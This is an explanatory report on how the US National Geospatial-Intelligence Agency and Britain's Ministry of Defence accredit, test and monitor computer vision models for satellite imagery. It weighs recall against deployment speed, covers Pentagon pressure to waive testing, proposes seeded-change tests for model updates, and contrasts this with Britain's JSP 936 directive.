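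According to *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025), NGA had accredited two models by May 2025, one in use in NGA Maven and one from a partner in the intelligence community. The agency had also set criteria for its model card, a document that normally describes a model's purpose, training data and performance.

In 2026 NGA began what SpaceNews called a "computer vision model accreditation campaign" and invited companies to put their models through a 90-day process. Accredited companies could gain an advantage in competing for contracts, because the government would regard their models as vetted. That gives companies good reason to take part but also to tune their models to the test, which makes it even more important to keep the test images secret.

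No pass mark appears to be public. Outsiders can't tell whether a model with a recall of 60% would pass, whether the mark differs between targeting and mapmaking, or whether a model needs accreditation again after an update. NGA has some reason for secrecy, since an adversary who knew that a detector found 30% of vehicles in snow would move its vehicles in snow. But NGA could publish the method, the size of the test and the conditions it covers without giving the scores. The conditions matter in a 90-day process, because a test that used only new images from May to July would include no northern winter.

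Accreditation also doesn't fix a model's recall in use, because the operator can still change the alert threshold afterwards.

The performance figures NGA releases are mostly about speed and use. Markham told Congress that NGA Maven has more than 30,000 active users and has cut the time needed to detect an object of interest by as much as 80% in some cases. Markham's statement doesn't include recall, and a search that takes a fifth of the time might find more objects than before or fewer. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that everyone wants a report card and that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He then said the best measure of a year's progress is "how quickly you're running inference," meaning how fast the models process an image.

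NGA also trains people who write or use AI software, through a course called GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT). The agency held pilot classes in April and May 2024 and planned to open the course more widely. Participants learn to assess the risks of using AI on imagery and sign a pledge to develop or use it responsibly. The course could help if it teaches users which changes a particular model tends to miss. The pledge will do less, given the earlier finding that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

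NGA can also try a company's product at no cost, before it has a requirement for one, under agreements called bailments. Whitworth counted 53 bailments since 2018, said more than a dozen had led to a contract or a research agreement, and said one could be set up in two weeks. A bailment could easily include a trial with a few hundred seeded changes.

### Pressure for rapid updates

Pierson objects to testing that freezes a model at the version the government approved. Adversaries change their equipment and camouflage while the approved model stays the same, and she calls the result "unilateral disarmament on a schedule." She wants one authorisation to cover retraining, updates and performance monitoring from the start. She also wants every computer vision project to begin with an operational sponsor, criteria for moving into regular use and a date when it will end if it hasn't met them.

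She is right that a frozen model gets worse as the world changes, and the monitoring in her plan leaves room for retesting. But she would rather judge a system under operational conditions than by "abstract performance metrics." Operational conditions are more realistic than a benchmark, but a commander can't tell from them what the software missed. Seeding changes into live operations would keep the realism and let him count misses.

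In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, says it wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. Officials must eliminate "blockers" in areas including certification and test and evaluation. The strategy also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The department argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

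The 30-day rule concerns commercial frontier models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, so it may not cover a detector that NGA has trained on its own images. It more plausibly covers a vision-language model that describes changes in words. NGA depends on companies for such models, and Markham has said that the agency has neither the time nor the expertise to build them.

The strategy also orders officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and what effect it has on the mission. Future funding depends mainly on use and effect. Recall, the share of real changes that a detector finds, isn't one of the named measures. A detector that misses half of the changes when snow is on the ground could still arrive on time and have thousands of users, and officials would see the problem in "mission impact" only if someone discovered the missed changes.

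The Pentagon already had procedures for testing AI. The Department of Defense's manual *DoDM 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, which tries out a system in realistic conditions, and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development. Neither is a statute, so the new board could probably waive steps that only these documents require. It is unclear whether the board has done so for any imagery system.

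At a conference in September 2025, Whitworth said that AI must be fully tested but that he did not want an approval process "where everyone sits and waits," according to AFCEA's *Terabytes From Space* (2025). He acknowledged that the law gives NGA only a coordinating role in setting standards for GEOINT AI. A command could therefore adopt an imagery model that NGA has not accredited. Whitworth said he wanted to prevent untested software from reaching the commands.

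If accreditation takes 90 days and updates come monthly, two more versions will arrive before the first has passed. But only a new model needs the full process. For an update, software can run the old and new versions on archived images, including images of snow, desert and jungle, within a day or so. The two versions can then run side by side on new images for two weeks while analysts check the disagreements. That leaves about two weeks for repairs before the next update. The operator should keep the old version ready so that switching back takes minutes.

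Some models change even faster. Whitworth described a system called GAMBLER that lets troops create models in the field in hours or days instead of months. No central office could accredit each of these models before use, but a unit could still carry a small test set of seeded changes and empty scenes. With 60 seeded changes, a measured recall of 95% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a badly failing model but not to choose between two good ones.

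### Britain's JSP 936

On paper, Britain's rules put more weight on testing after deployment. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) is a ministry-wide directive on AI. Its cover note calls for adopting AI "at pace" and gives equal importance to assuring the ministry's leaders and staff, Parliament and the public that adoption is safe and responsible. The note treats assurance as part of modernising, unlike the American strategy, which treats testing as something that can slow the race.

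*Principles into Practice*, a tool for project teams that the ministry's research laboratory helped to create, lists monitoring as its own stage in the life of an AI system, during which teams should regularly assess performance, report incidents and malfunctions, and act on what they learn. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ministry also describes assurance as a repeated cycle in its guidance for suppliers, and asks them for system cards as well as model cards. A system card records the risks of the whole system and its surroundings. For change detection, it could include the threshold, the age of the baselines and the share of cloudy days, which all affect recall but are not part of the model.

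It is harder to say how well this works for imagery. A directive for the whole ministry can't sensibly set one recall requirement for both truck detectors and office software, so each project has to choose its own. Part 2 of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from the same project. Teams can't report a missed change as an incident if they never learn of it, so they would need seeded changes as well as incident reports.
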